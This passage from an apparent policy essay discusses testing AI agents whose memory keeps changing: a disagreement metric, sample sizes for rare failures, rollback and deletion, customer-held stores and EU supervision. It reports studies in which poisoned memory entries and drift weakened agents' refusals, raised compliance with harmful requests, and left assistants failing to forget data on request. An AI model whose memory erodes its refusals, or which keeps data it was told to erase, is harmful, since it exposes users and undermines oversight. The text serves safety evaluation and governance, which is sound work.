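where $v$ is the verdict on the agent's answer, safe or unsafe, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. If memory makes ten answers unsafe and ten others safe, the overall rate stays level but $d_t$ counts all 20. Because models vary from run to run, the tester would first have to measure how much $d_t$ moves when $M_0$ is compared with itself.

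Another concern in the post is that a system under constant evaluation will learn from the tests. A read-only snapshot of its memory avoids this, which is an advantage of memory over continual changes to the weights.

Counting edits to the store would take less work but would be unreliable. One bad shopping routine and one well-rated refund each did a lot of damage in earlier experiments, while a long list of new phone numbers might have no effect. Inhar's proposal to retest only the tasks that could retrieve a changed item is more promising, but it requires knowing what the search will return.

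Any such scheme needs many test runs to detect rare failures. If an agent gives no unsafe answer to 300 independent test requests, the tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on requests of that kind is below 1%, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. A provider with 1,000 customers, each with a separate store, would need 300,000 runs to establish this once for each customer.

The post also suggests separating the stable parts of a system, which hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Agents with fixed weights already have this separation, but their refusals still weakened in several experiments because the stable part responds to whatever input the learning part supplies.

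### Rollback and deletion

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend being able to suspend memory updates when a risk appears. Suspension stops new lessons but leaves the old ones active, and Zhao and colleagues found more compliance with harmful requests even when the memory store was not being updated. Restoring an earlier snapshot of the memory removes everything learned since, good and bad. Neither measure reverses what the agent has already done, such as rejecting an applicant.

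Removing a single item can work well, as it did with the bad shopping routine in Zhang and colleagues' study. But Yang and colleagues' cleaning left one user's definitions in the stored code, and the assistants in *GateMem* didn't reliably forget information on request.

Chen and colleagues point out that a single success proves an attack works, but proving a recovery takes much more evidence. To show that a bad memory no longer has any influence, a tester has to check the later situations in which it, or anything derived from it, could come back, including after the agent starts learning again.

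### Stores that belong to customers

All these measures work only if someone is allowed to look at the store. The provider knows how to test the hiring tool, but the customer holds the notes on applicants, which may mention illnesses or pregnancies. For police systems, Recital 155 excludes law enforcement users' sensitive operational data from the provider's monitoring.

To get round this, the provider could send its test requests to the customer, who would run them on a local snapshot and return only the scores. The provider would then see that the customer's tool had become less fair, but not which lesson was responsible. Testing for bias may also require sensitive data. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow providers and customers to process such data for this purpose, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

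Regulators have stronger powers, which are divided between authorities. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office usually has sole responsibility for supervising that company. It can order access to the system and require the company to keep data, which could plausibly include memory snapshots. The AI Office doesn't have sole responsibility for supervising an independent customer, so a national authority may be responsible for a memory store on that customer's own servers.

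Versioning also conflicts with deletion. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. If a rejected applicant uses that right, the company may have to remove the person's details from old snapshots as well as the current store. It would then no longer have an exact copy of the system that rejected them. If it kept only a cryptographic fingerprint of the old snapshot, it could prove that the snapshot had changed, but nobody could run the test again.
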